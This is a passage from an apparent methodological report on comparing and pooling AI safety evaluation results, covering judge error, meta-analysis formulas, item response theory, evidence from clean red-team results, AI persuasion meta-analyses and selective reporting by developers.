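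This problem is worse between developers because their models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge reports harmful-answer rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more of the first system's harmful answers and raises more false alarms about the second's harmless ones. A single accuracy figure would not reveal this difference. They also cite an experiment in which the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge gave 64% and 36%.

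Correcting for the judge's average error can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. A different method, which used separate human-labelled answers for each model, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, which was far too much. This was a capability test with two small models, so the exact numbers won't apply to safety tests, but the same problem should be possible there. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and weaken their claims when those rates are poor or differ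 a lot between models.

### Descriptive and normative claims

"The judge flagged 18 of 400 answers" is a descriptive claim, while "the model is safe enough to release" is a normative one. Under the rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for conference papers, a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench is descriptive until a paper uses it to justify a normative conclusion. The distinction is less clear in practice. They class a HarmBench pass rate as normative in a table of examples, presumably because developers seldom publish one for any other purpose.

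A run record can contain the full descriptive claim. It can also support an inferential claim, such as "the model would comply with about 1.5% of requests like these", if it includes how the evaluator chose the requests and how often the judge errs. It can't establish the normative claim that this rate is low enough, because that depends on what the requests are for, how many people would send them and what harm would follow. For example, a 1.5% rate could be tolerable for requests for rude jokes but disastrous for requests about biological weapons.

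A nanopublication could still record that Developer C considers its model safe enough, with the date, the threshold it used and links to the test results. Readers could use the record as evidence of what the developer claimed and on what grounds. A program that collects records should keep such claims separate from measured rates, and it shouldn't count five developers' statements that their models are safe as five results.

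### Why EvalSafetyGap has no pooled result

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies from 2018 to 2026, out of 2,734 records that their main search identified. They did not calculate an overall effect because the studies used different benchmarks, threat models (assumptions about who is attacking and how), judges, disclosures and theoretical frameworks. They also avoided comparing numbers between papers when a difference in method changed what was being estimated. If a study didn't report its judge or number of attempts, they kept only a narrower claim, stated in words.

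Their decision not to pool the 373 studies seems right, because the studies cover topics from contaminated benchmarks to the internal workings of models, and an average across them would be meaningless. That doesn't rule out pooling other safety results. A set of twenty tests of one safety method, with similar requests and the same counting rule, would be a much better candidate.

The same paper comes closer to the problem when it compares ten models. It puts public figures on a common scale and combines them into composite safety scores. Ulurmak and Kurban call this an illustration, not a ranking, because the figures come from different test methods. They mark 13 of the 70 underlying values as estimates, but their table of sources labels 27 that way, including eight of the ten rates for 100 attempts. Elsewhere, they warn against extrapolating such a rate from a single-attempt result without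 stating the assumptions. A reader who copied only the composite scores into a database would lose these cautions.

### Whether rough comparisons are good enough

A company choosing a model, or a regulator deciding which one to inspect first, can't wait for perfect measurements, and may not need them if the question is only whether one model is much worse than another.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model grade six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 differently worded sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending only on the wording, but it was the highest of the six under all 12 wordings. MiniMax M2's rate was always the lowest or tied for lowest. The middle of the ranking was not stable, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places. Zhang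 had no human grades to show which wording came closest to the true rates.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found a similar pattern in a capability test. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, form 45 pairs. To rank one entry above another, Huang required a lead of at least two points that chance was unlikely to explain. Five pairs met this standard, 39 were too close to call, and the result for one depended on how much weight each software project received. No pair met the standard after a stricter correction for making 45 comparisons at once.

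*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares models only roughly. Its judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons warns readers not to treat the rates as precise but considers the judge stable enough for relative grades. If those error rates applied to every answer, a perfectly safe model would score about 38% unsafe, and a true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to less than five. The ranking would be reliable only if the judge made similar mistakes about both models, and MLCommons acknowledges that the judge's errors may vary between systems.

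So a large gap can be informative even with a poor judge, as long as the estimands match. If they don't, the mismatch alone can produce a large gap. The gap between 1% and 39.5% came entirely from counting attempts differently. Readers should therefore check the estimands before deciding whether a difference is big enough to matter.

### Fields for testing comparability

Ulurmak and Kurban list six things that a safety test must specify before anyone can interpret it: the behaviour that counts as harmful, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and stopping rule, the judge, the effect on harmless requests, and the exact system. Combined with the requirements of Chouldechova and colleagues, Fiedler and Huang, they suggest these fields for a record:

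| Subject | Fields | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Definition of a harmful answer; rules for partial answers and refusals | Whether both tests count the same behaviour |
| Requests | Source, method of selection, mix of harms, and the wider population they represent | Whether both rates are about the same kind of use |
| Conditions | Model version, system prompt, settings, tools, safeguards, and the tester's access to the model | Whether both tests put the system in a similar situation |
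| Attempts | Number per request, rule for combining them, stopping rule, and whether later attempts adapt | Whether the rates count the same event |
| Judge | Version and full instructions; error rates on this model's answers; number of human-checked answers | Whether the judge could have created the difference |
| Harmless requests | Refusal rate | Whether a safer score only reflects more refusals |
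| Uncertainty | Counts, confidence interval, and the sources of variation it covers | Whether chance could explain the difference |
| Intended use | The claim that the result supports, and the smallest difference that would matter | Whether the evidence fits the conclusion |

The schema that Batzner and colleagues developed has named fields for many of the settings, the judge and the statistical uncertainty. The rest could go in its free-form details, under agreed names. The judge's error rates are probably the most valuable addition and the one that takes the most work to measure, since people have to grade a sample of each model's answers.

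Item-level data makes some of these fields less critical, because readers can rescore the answers themselves, but it can't supply attempts that nobody made.

Developer A's trained model and Developer C's original model both complied with 20 of 400 requests, so a database would list both at 5%. If the records showed that A's requests were about weapons and C's were about insults, the two rates would not be comparable. If the requests and counting rules matched, the reader would still need to check how accurate the judges were. C's judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, which puts C's true rate near 2%. If A's judge had never been checked against human judgments, A's true rate could be lower than C's or several times higher, so the reader could not conclude that the two models are equally safe.

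## Statistical methods for combining results

One developer's safety test is often too small to show whether a safety method works. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests and a change that halves this rate. A test with HarmBench's 400 requests has only a 19% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 requests before the change and 3,700 after it. Ten developers with 400 requests each would together have enough. The usual way to combine such results is meta-analysis, the set of methods medical researchers use to combine trials.

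### Pooling three developers' results

Suppose that Developers B and C apply Developer A's safety training method, T, to their own models. Each developer sends its model 400 harmful requests before training and 400 after it. For now, assume that the tests meet the conditions for comparison in the previous section. The numbers of compliant answers are:

| Developer | Before | After | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
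|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.59 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.72 |

The odds of compliance are the number of compliant answers divided by the number of other answers. The odds ratio divides the odds after training by the odds before it. For A,

OR = (20 / 380) / (40 / 360) ≈ 0.47

A ratio below 1 means that the model complies less often after training. Odds ratios are convenient for records because it doesn't matter whether a developer counts harmful answers or safe ones. Counting safe answers inverts the ratio from 0.47 to 2.11, which carries the same information. Ratios of percentages depend on which answers the developer counts. A's harmful answers fell by half, but its safe answers rose only from 90% to 95%.

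Analysts pool the logarithms of the odds ratios, since a halving and a doubling are then equally far from zero. Let yᵢ be the log odds ratio for developer i. If the answers before and after training are independent, its variance is the sum of one over each of the four counts. For A,

v = 1/20 + 1/380 + 1/40 + 1/360 ≈ 0.080

The small counts make up nearly all of this, so a record that gives only percentages is of little use for pooling.

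**Fixed-effect pooling** assumes that method T has the same true effect on every model and that the results differ only by chance. Each result gets a weight wᵢ = 1/vᵢ, and the pooled estimate is

ȳ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σ wᵢ)

The weights are 12.4 for A, 15.6 for B and 9.0 for C. The pooled odds ratio is about 0.49, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.68. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) uses this method to combine two experiments on whether people choose differently when an AI is said to predict their choice. The method assumes one true effect, which is easier to defend for those two experiments than for three companies' models.

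Cochran's Q tests the assumption by adding up the weighted squared distances from the pooled estimate:

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

If there were no real differences between the k results, Q would average k − 1, which is 2 here. The observed Q is 4.7. Chance alone would produce a value at least this high about 9% of the time, so the test is inconclusive.

I² converts Q into the estimated share of the variation that goes beyond chance:

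I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q ≈ 58%

I² depends on the size of the tests as well as the differences between studies, though people often read it as the size of those differences. If each developer had sent 4,000 requests and their percentages had stayed the same, I² would be 96%.

The between-study variance, τ², does measure the size of the differences. A common estimate, from DerSimonian and Laird, is

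τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ) ≈ 0.11

Its square root is 0.34 on the log scale, so a typical developer's true odds ratio would differ from the average by a factor of about 1.4.

**Random-effects pooling** assumes that each developer has its own true effect and estimates the average of those effects. Its weights, 1/(vᵢ + τ²), are more equal, at 5.2, 5.6 and 4.5. C's share of the total rises from 24% to 29%, and the pooled odds ratio moves to 0.52, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.85. At that ratio, a model that complies with 10% of requests before training would comply with about 5.4% afterwards.

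### What three developers cannot establish

Three results are too few to estimate τ² precisely, but the interval of 0.31 to 0.85, which seems to show that method T works on average, is calculated as if τ² were known. The Hartung–Knapp method allows for this uncertainty and gives an interval of 0.17 to 1.60, which includes an odds ratio of 1 (no effect). The usual formula for predicting the true odds ratio at a fourth developer gives a range of roughly 0.002 to 110, which is wide enough to include almost any effect.

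Three results are also too few to establish why C differs. Without C, the fixed-effect odds ratio would be 0.41 and Q would be only 0.5, so C accounts for most of the disagreement. C's model may respond less to the training, or it may have had less room to improve because it started at 5%. C may also have used harder requests. Judge error may contribute too, since correcting for the judge's 3% false-alarm rate would move C's odds ratio from 0.90 to about 0.75.

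An evaluator who runs several companies' models through one planned experiment avoids many of these problems. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, includes such an experiment on six models, among them GPT 6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4. It tests whether agents behave more safely when their instructions state a check they need to make. The researchers fixed the analysis plan and code before they had the results. Stating the check raised the pooled safety rate by 0.3 percentage points in one version of the tasks and 2.3 in another. Both intervals include zero but extend only about three points either way, so the experiment rules out a large average effect on these tasks. Three developers' separate tests of method T could not support that kind of negative conclusion.

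### Reused requests and shared errors

The calculation so far treats the answers before and after training as independent. In practice a developer would normally send the same 400 requests both times, and a request that defeats the model before training is more likely to defeat it afterwards. The variance of the log odds ratio then becomes v − 2c, where

c = n(n·k₁₂ − k₁k₂) / [k₁(n − k₁)k₂(n − k₂)]

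Here n is the number of requests, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of compliant answers before and after, and k₁₂ is the number of requests that the model complied with both times.

A's record gives k₁ = 40 and k₂ = 20, but k₁₂ could be anything from 0 to 20. If all 20 failures after training were among the original 40, the interval for A's odds ratio would narrow from 0.27–0.83 to 0.34–0.66. If none were, training would have fixed all 40 original failures and caused 20 new ones, and the interval would be slightly wider than 0.27–0.83.

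The effect on the pooled result can be much larger. Suppose every remaining failure at all three developers was also an original failure. C's model would then have changed its behaviour on only two requests, which would make C's small effect look very precise. C would get about 70% of the fixed-effect weight, the pooled odds ratio would rise from 0.49 to 0.71, and Q would rise from 4.7 to about 31. The formula is crude with only two changes, but the direction of these shifts is right. The totals are the same in both calculations, so only item-level data can show which is closer to the truth. A developer that has to keep its requests secret could still publish k₁₂.

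Results can also share a baseline. If Developer A compared three safety prompts with one run without a prompt, chance error in that run would distort all three comparisons in the same direction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) handles this problem in experiments on people where several warnings share one control group. The researchers calculate how strongly the estimates vary together and include these covariances in the pooling model. For log odds ratios with separate treatment runs, the covariance is the part of the variance that comes from the baseline. With 40 compliant answers out of 400 in A's baseline run, the covariance is 1/40 + 1/360, or about 0.028.

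Errors can be common to several developers too. If A, B and C all use the same public requests, and method T happens to handle those requests unusually well, all three will overstate its benefit. For k results with equal variance σ² and correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the average is

(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If three results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of their mean is two-thirds of σ², so the mean is only as precise as one from 1.5 independent results. Adding results from more developers cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

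Sharing an AI judge can also bias the combined estimate. If the judge overlooks a type of harmful answer that becomes more frequent after training, every developer that uses it will report too large an improvement. Cochran's Q won't detect this, because shared errors make results agree. A low I² is therefore weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate when developers use the same judge than when they use different ones.

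When one source supplies many results, analysts often use a three-level model:

yᵢⱼ = μ + ξⱼ + ζᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

A three-level meta-analysis models each result as the overall average plus a difference between studies, a difference within the study, and sampling error. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) applied this model to 195 accuracy scores from 20 studies of software that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The average accuracy was 80%. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% within them, so a score from another study usually added more information than another score from the same study.

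*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together, also uses three levels. As a check, it repeats the analysis treating all effects from one paper as dependent, since experiments in the same paper may share methods and faults. For safety results, the analyst could group by developer, set of requests or judge, but only if the records identify them.

### Regression on recorded settings

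Meta-regression tries to explain why results differ. It adds recorded features, such as the harness or the model family, to the pooling model:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

If xᵢ is 1 for tests in Codex and 0 for tests in another harness, β₁ estimates the average difference between the two harnesses. The term uᵢ covers real differences that the harness doesn't explain, and eᵢ is sampling error.

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) applies this approach to 64,380 records of software agents at work, from 126 combinations of model and framework (the equivalent of a harness). The researchers estimate how each type of behaviour relates to the outcome within each combination, then pool the 126 estimates with random effects. They also test whether the framework or the model family explains the differences between the estimates. A single regression on all the records would have mixed up relationships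 within a combination with differences between combinations.

Regression also works well when one evaluator varies a feature on purpose. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested messages from 24 language models on 25,982 American adults and regressed persuasiveness on the logarithm of each model's parameter count. The same analysis would be difficult with the Every Eval Ever database. Batzner and colleagues report that, averaged over its source formats, only 3% of results include a parameter count.

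The method doesn't help with only three developers. If each one uses its own harness, the regression can't separate the harness's effect from the developer's. Adding any two features would usually fit the three odds ratios perfectly, because the model would then have three coefficients, which can reproduce any three numbers. No data would be left to test whether those features explain the differences.

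Missing settings cause a different problem. An analyst can drop the incomplete records, but if most records lack a temperature, this leaves a small and probably unusual sample. The analyst can instead code missing values as their own category, as Rohde and colleagues did when a study didn't give its number of feature extraction methods (ways of turning text into numbers). The coefficient for "Not specified" was 0.014, with an interval of −0.110 to 0.139. Even a large coefficient would have shown only that studies that left out this number had different scores, and nothing about the methods themselves. Similarly, a regression could show that safety results without a named judge look better, but not which judge caused the difference.

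Adding features to a model doesn't necessarily explain more of the variation between studies. Rohde and colleagues' fullest model had 29 coefficients for 20 studies and explained about a third of that variation, and a version with six coefficients explained about as much.

### Linking models through shared items

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can compare models that took partly different tests. The simplest version gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each item i a difficulty bᵢ. The probability of a correct answer is

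P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. On a safety test, a correct answer would be a safe one, and an item's difficulty would measure how hard it is to answer safely.

Suppose Developers A and B each test their own model on 200 requests, of which 100 are common to both tests:

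| | Shared requests answered safely | Other requests answered safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 73% | 61.5% |
| Model B | 73% | 27% | 50% |

Model A has the better total, but model B did better on the requests that both received. If the requests within each group are equally difficult, the shared results imply that model B is one unit better than model A. B's other requests must then have been three units harder than A's, which explains B's lower total.

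Without shared items or shared models, nothing connects the two scales. An analyst could add 1 to every ability and every difficulty in one test, and the predictions would stay the same because θ − b wouldn't change. Even with shared items, the link would be wrong if Developer B had trained its model on the shared requests or used a more lenient judge, since either would make its model look safer than it is. The statistical model also assumes a single scale, so it fits badly if one AI model is weak on weapons and another on self-harm.

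Batzner and colleagues tried the one-parameter model on three sets of item-level data from Every Eval Ever:

| Test | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 69 |
| Wordle Arena (word puzzles) | 63 | 46 |
| JudgeBench (judging other models' answers) | 350 | 55 |

The Wordle items were generally harder than the GPQA items and varied more in difficulty. Batzner and colleagues suggest that models may soon master GPQA while some Wordle items remain difficult.

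The analysis shows that one program can read all three datasets through the common format, but it doesn't link their results. The researchers fitted a separate model to each test, so the three scales have no common zero point, and the comparison of difficulty depends on the three groups of models being similarly able. The one-parameter version also assumes that every item separates strong from weak models equally well, which earlier work on MMLU items contradicts. None of the three tests measures harmful behaviour, so the analysis didn't test whether this method can link developers' safety results.

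### What clean results add up to

Developers sometimes report that a test produced no harmful answers. The odds-ratio method then fails, because the variance includes one over the number of harmful answers. Analysts often add 0.5 to every count to avoid this, but when harms are rare, this can strongly affect the result. If a model gives no harmful answers before or after training, the data contain no information about the odds ratio.

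Kaur asks how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose the model's true harm rate is either p₁, which is too high, or p₀, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result would be in each case:

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the result would now give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

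The evidence depends heavily on how rare the harm is:

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

Zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about very rare ones. If the prompts are independent, this result puts the failure rate for such prompts below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

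Now suppose that five developers each report a clean result on 520 prompts. Multiplying the five likelihood ratios gives

0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27

This is correct only if the tests are independent and all five models have the same harm rate. The figure then compares "all five have a rate of 0.1%" with "all five have a rate of 0.05%". If the rates can differ, the other four companies' results provide no evidence about the fifth model, whose likelihood ratio is still 0.77.

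The upper bounds show the same problem. Zero failures in 2,600 prompts puts the five models' average rate below about 0.12%, but any one model could still have a rate of up to 0.57%. If four models never complied and the fifth complied 0.5% of the time, all five tests would still find zero failures about 7% of the time, so the bound on the average can't be used as a bound for each model.

Prompts that resemble each other weaken the evidence further. Test designers often write many variants of one idea, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

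effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of variants per idea and ρ is the correlation between answers to variants of the same idea. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153, and the likelihood ratio of 0.77 rises to roughly 0.93. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the clusters directly.

Analysts also need to know what each developer counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four failures on 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur notes that the card can be used to estimate the share of prompts that caused a failure, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience. In a preliminary review of nine developers' disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None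 of the nine described the correlation between answers.

When an expert attacks a model and adapts each attempt to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. One campaign can still provide stronger evidence than a large benchmark. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If it also succeeded against 85% of safe models, the ratio would be 0.67, and a failure would be much weaker evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore need the attack's success rate against both unsafe and safe models to interpret a failed campaign. They can estimate the first rate by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but the second is harder to estimate because someone has to establish that a model is safe.

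### Two meta-analyses of AI persuasion

How persuasive AI is compared with humans matters for manipulation and propaganda. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared the two directly. Their search found 112 different papers, and they read 49 in full. They excluded 38 because of the study design and four because the papers lacked the necessary statistics. They requested the missing statistics but didn't receive enough information to include those four.

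This left seven studies with 12 effects and 17,422 participants. None reported a standardised effect, so the team calculated one from means, standard deviations and test statistics. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value here means the AI was more persuasive.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, gave almost the same question to a system of AI agents. The system searched for papers, extracted the statistics and pooled them in about half an hour, at a cost of around $1.50. Its answer was different:

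| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effects | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.02 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.2, a tolerance taken from earlier research on reanalysis. That seems too generous, since the manual analysis found no clear difference between AI and humans, while the automated one found a significant advantage for AI messages over their controls. The two intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093.

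The most important reason is probably the comparison group. Hölbling and colleagues required human-written messages as the comparison. The automated system's question allowed "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which lets in neutral texts that don't try to persuade anyone. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, show how much this matters. These are the differences in support for a policy on a 101-point scale:

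| Experiment | AI message compared with neutral text | AI message compared with human message |
|---|---|---|
| 1: smoking ban | +3.62 | +0.26 |
| 2: assault weapons ban | +1.81 | −0.52 |
| 3: four other policies | +3.15 | Not tested |

All three differences from neutral text are statistically significant, but neither of the two differences from human messages is. The automated analysis includes the third experiment, which had no human-written messages, so at least one of its effects measures something different from what the manual analysis measures.

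The automated system also counted some evidence twice. Its list of effects includes all three of Bai and colleagues' experiments under the published title, and again under what appears to be an earlier title of the same paper. The system removes duplicates by comparing titles, so it misses them when a paper's title has changed. Counted twice, these three experiments supply six of the seven effects in its politics category.

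Other experiments appear several times because the system extracted more than one outcome. Two experiments on vaccine messages contribute three effects each. The 20 effects come from about 11 experiments, but the pooling model treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Taherinezhad and colleagues left out each effect in turn to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them. This check can't detect the duplicates, because one copy stays in when the other is removed.

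The two analyses also used different sets of studies. The automated one missed two of the seven studies in the manual analysis, one because its search didn't find the paper and the other because it couldn't get the full text. One of the missing papers supplied 8,411 participants, almost half of the manual analysis's total. The automated analysis also added a study of people's message preferences, which the manual analysis's lead author judged irrelevant.

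Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the literature search. Their tables suggest that the comparison group and the repeated effects also contributed, but nobody has rerun the analysis with each fault corrected in turn, so it is unknown how much each one contributed.

The manual analysis also has weaknesses. Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, the conversation format and the topic one at a time, and none clearly explained the differences between studies. A regression with all three seemed to explain 82% of the variation, and several coefficients became significant. The estimate for GPT-3 models changed from slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models to significantly more persuasive. But the regression fitted six coefficients to 12 effects, and the team warns that it may be overfitted. Both analyses also rely mostly on models from 2025 or earlier, so neither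 pooled figure is a good estimate of how persuasive late-2026 models are.

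## Who supplies the records and what stays out of them

Statistical methods can use only recorded results, so how far readers can trust a pooled estimate depends partly on who contributes the records and which results they leave out.

### Where the records come from

Volunteers do most of the work on Every Eval Ever. The coalition behind it has more than 500 members, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich help lead the project, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Major contributors can become co-authors of the project's papers, which probably appeals to academics more than to companies.

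Most contributors import scores that someone else has published. Volunteers have written converters for more than a dozen public leaderboards, so a leaderboard can become a large source of records without its operator doing anything.

Very few of the results come from AI developers. In the list of sources that Batzner and colleagues published for May 2026, ByteDance's Seed team has 261 results, Google DeepMind 108 and Amazon Science 16, which together make up less than 0.2% of the database. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The list gives the source of each score, not the person who uploaded it, so the companies may not have submitted even these 385 results. ByteDance's and Amazon's results probably come from Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, two coding leaderboards that these companies run and that cover many developers' models.

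Fewer records come directly from an evaluator's logs. One in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* is from the evaluation group Arcadia Impact, which ran xAI's Grok 2 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The record gives the exact version of Inspect and marks the evaluator as third-party.

Evaluation groups have their own reasons to use shared tools. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) announced that the group would drop its in-house harness for Inspect after a three-month trial. Rewriting its tests for each partner's software had been painful, and Apollo wanted to stop duplicating other groups' work. A group that switches to Inspect can also use the existing converter to produce records.

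The format has spread a little beyond AI research. In May 2026, contributors to Drupal, a system for building websites, chose it for test results from Drupal's AI modules, according to the project's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*. They had wanted their own top-level field, but the schema doesn't allow one, so they put Drupal's details in the free-form section. Most of the software had not yet been written.

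There is no public sign that any frontier developer regularly submits its own structured results. EvalEval asks all developers to submit data through their own Hugging Face accounts and offers a verified mark in return, but it names no company that has done so. Hugging Face's Community Evals is also open to developers, but most closed models have no page on the site where a score could appear. EvalEval's tool for copying scores to model pages skips these models.

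Google has supplied a test, Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, rather than results. It is a private benchmark for agents and one of the tests that Hugging Face supports directly. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes scores for six open models, and Rogge's team ran the tests on Hugging Face's computers.

### What happens to system-card results

Some of the capability scores in system cards reach the database through aggregators such as LLM Stats. Results on dangerous capabilities seem to reach it rarely, and none of the 25 most common tests is dedicated to safety. Developers often run dangerous-capability tests with secret questions and in-house software, so there is no public leaderboard for volunteers to import.

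Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones. They conclude that independent reporting is more common for safety. That is true of the benchmarks in their collection, but the 0.8% may be low because developers' private safety tests are missing from the collection and so can't count as developer-only results.

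The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* makes the same complaint about internal evaluations in general, which companies run and report but outsiders cannot use. Published reports can also lack detail. The EvalEval Coalition's summary of its research on social impacts gave developers' reports an average score of 0.72 out of 3, compared with 2.62 for third-party evaluations. Many developers had reported no evaluation of social impacts.

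### Who saves money and who takes the risk

Shared records save money because evaluators don't have to repeat tests. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of re-running the database's 230,000 results under three sets of prices:

| Estimate | Price per million tokens (input / output) | AI judge included | Cost per result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.10 / $0.40 | No | $0.018 | about $4,000 |
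| Middle | $3 / $15 | Yes | $0.96 | about $221,000 |
| High | $5 / $25 | Yes | $1.60 | about $368,000 |

All three assume 1,000 questions per test, with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output for each question. An AI judge adds 60%. The researchers think the low figure is probably unrealistic because it applies the price of a very cheap model to every test.

The assumption of 20 output tokens fits multiple-choice questions but not models that reason at length. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens per question, one test would cost about $30 at the middle price, even without a judge. Agents cost even more, and the database's results for CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing scientific papers, include runs that cost $68 to $412 each. Even the high estimate is therefore likely far too low for current models.

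A record saves money only if it contains enough detail for someone to rely on it. If it omits the harness or system prompt, an analyst who needs that information may have to repeat the test.

The savings also go mainly to people who didn't run the original test. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. A developer has already paid for its test, and to publish a full record it may also have to write a converter for its in-house harness, check every field for secrets and answer questions about the result.

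The larger drawback is probably the risk of an unfavourable comparison. Suppose that Developers A and C, the invented companies from earlier sections, both report that their models comply with 5% of harmful requests. If A also publishes all 400 answers, critics can regrade them with a stricter judge and announce that the rate is really 8%. C has published only its average, so nobody can regrade its answers, and A may look worse because it was more open.

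Evaluation Cards tries to reduce this advantage by displaying missing fields next to completed ones. Reuel and colleagues say that a missing safety benchmark result is itself informative. But they chose not to grade developers or rank them by completeness, so a company that discloses little faces only mild embarrassment.

Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, is more optimistic. He told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once a community sets a new standard, and that small providers have the most to gain from fuller records. That seems plausible for small companies, which can't rely on a famous name to make customers trust their scores. The largest developers have less reason to join.

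### How selective reporting biases a pooled result

A developer that chooses which results to publish can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Suppose that 20 developers test a safety method that does nothing. Each sends its model 400 harmful requests before and after applying the method, and the true compliance rate is 10% both times. By chance, about half of the developers will measure a lower rate after applying the method. If only those developers publish, the pooled result will show an improvement that doesn't exist.

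The size of the error follows from a standard formula. Let y be a developer's log odds ratio, with true value θ and standard error σ, and suppose that the developer publishes only if y is below zero. The average published result is

E[y | y < 0] = θ − σ × φ(−θ/σ) / Φ(−θ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. In the example θ is 0 and σ is 0.236, so the average is about −0.19, an odds ratio of 0.83. Fixed-effect pooling of ten such results would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.96, so a reader would conclude that the method works.

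Cochran's Q would not flag a problem. It should average 9 for ten results that differ only by chance, but here it would average about 3, because the selection has removed every result on one side of zero and the published results therefore agree unusually well.

The error is proportional to σ, so larger tests reduce it. With 4,000 requests instead of 400, the average published odds ratio would be 0.94. But a larger test doesn't help if the developer tries many methods and publishes the best one.

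Developers and other evaluators can also report selectively within a single test. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, a newsletter article, warns that people who have seen a model's performance may remove confusing items or rewrite prompts that produced poor answers. They could also report whichever snapshot, judge or number of attempts gives the best score. The final record could describe the reported test completely and accurately but omit the alternatives they tried.

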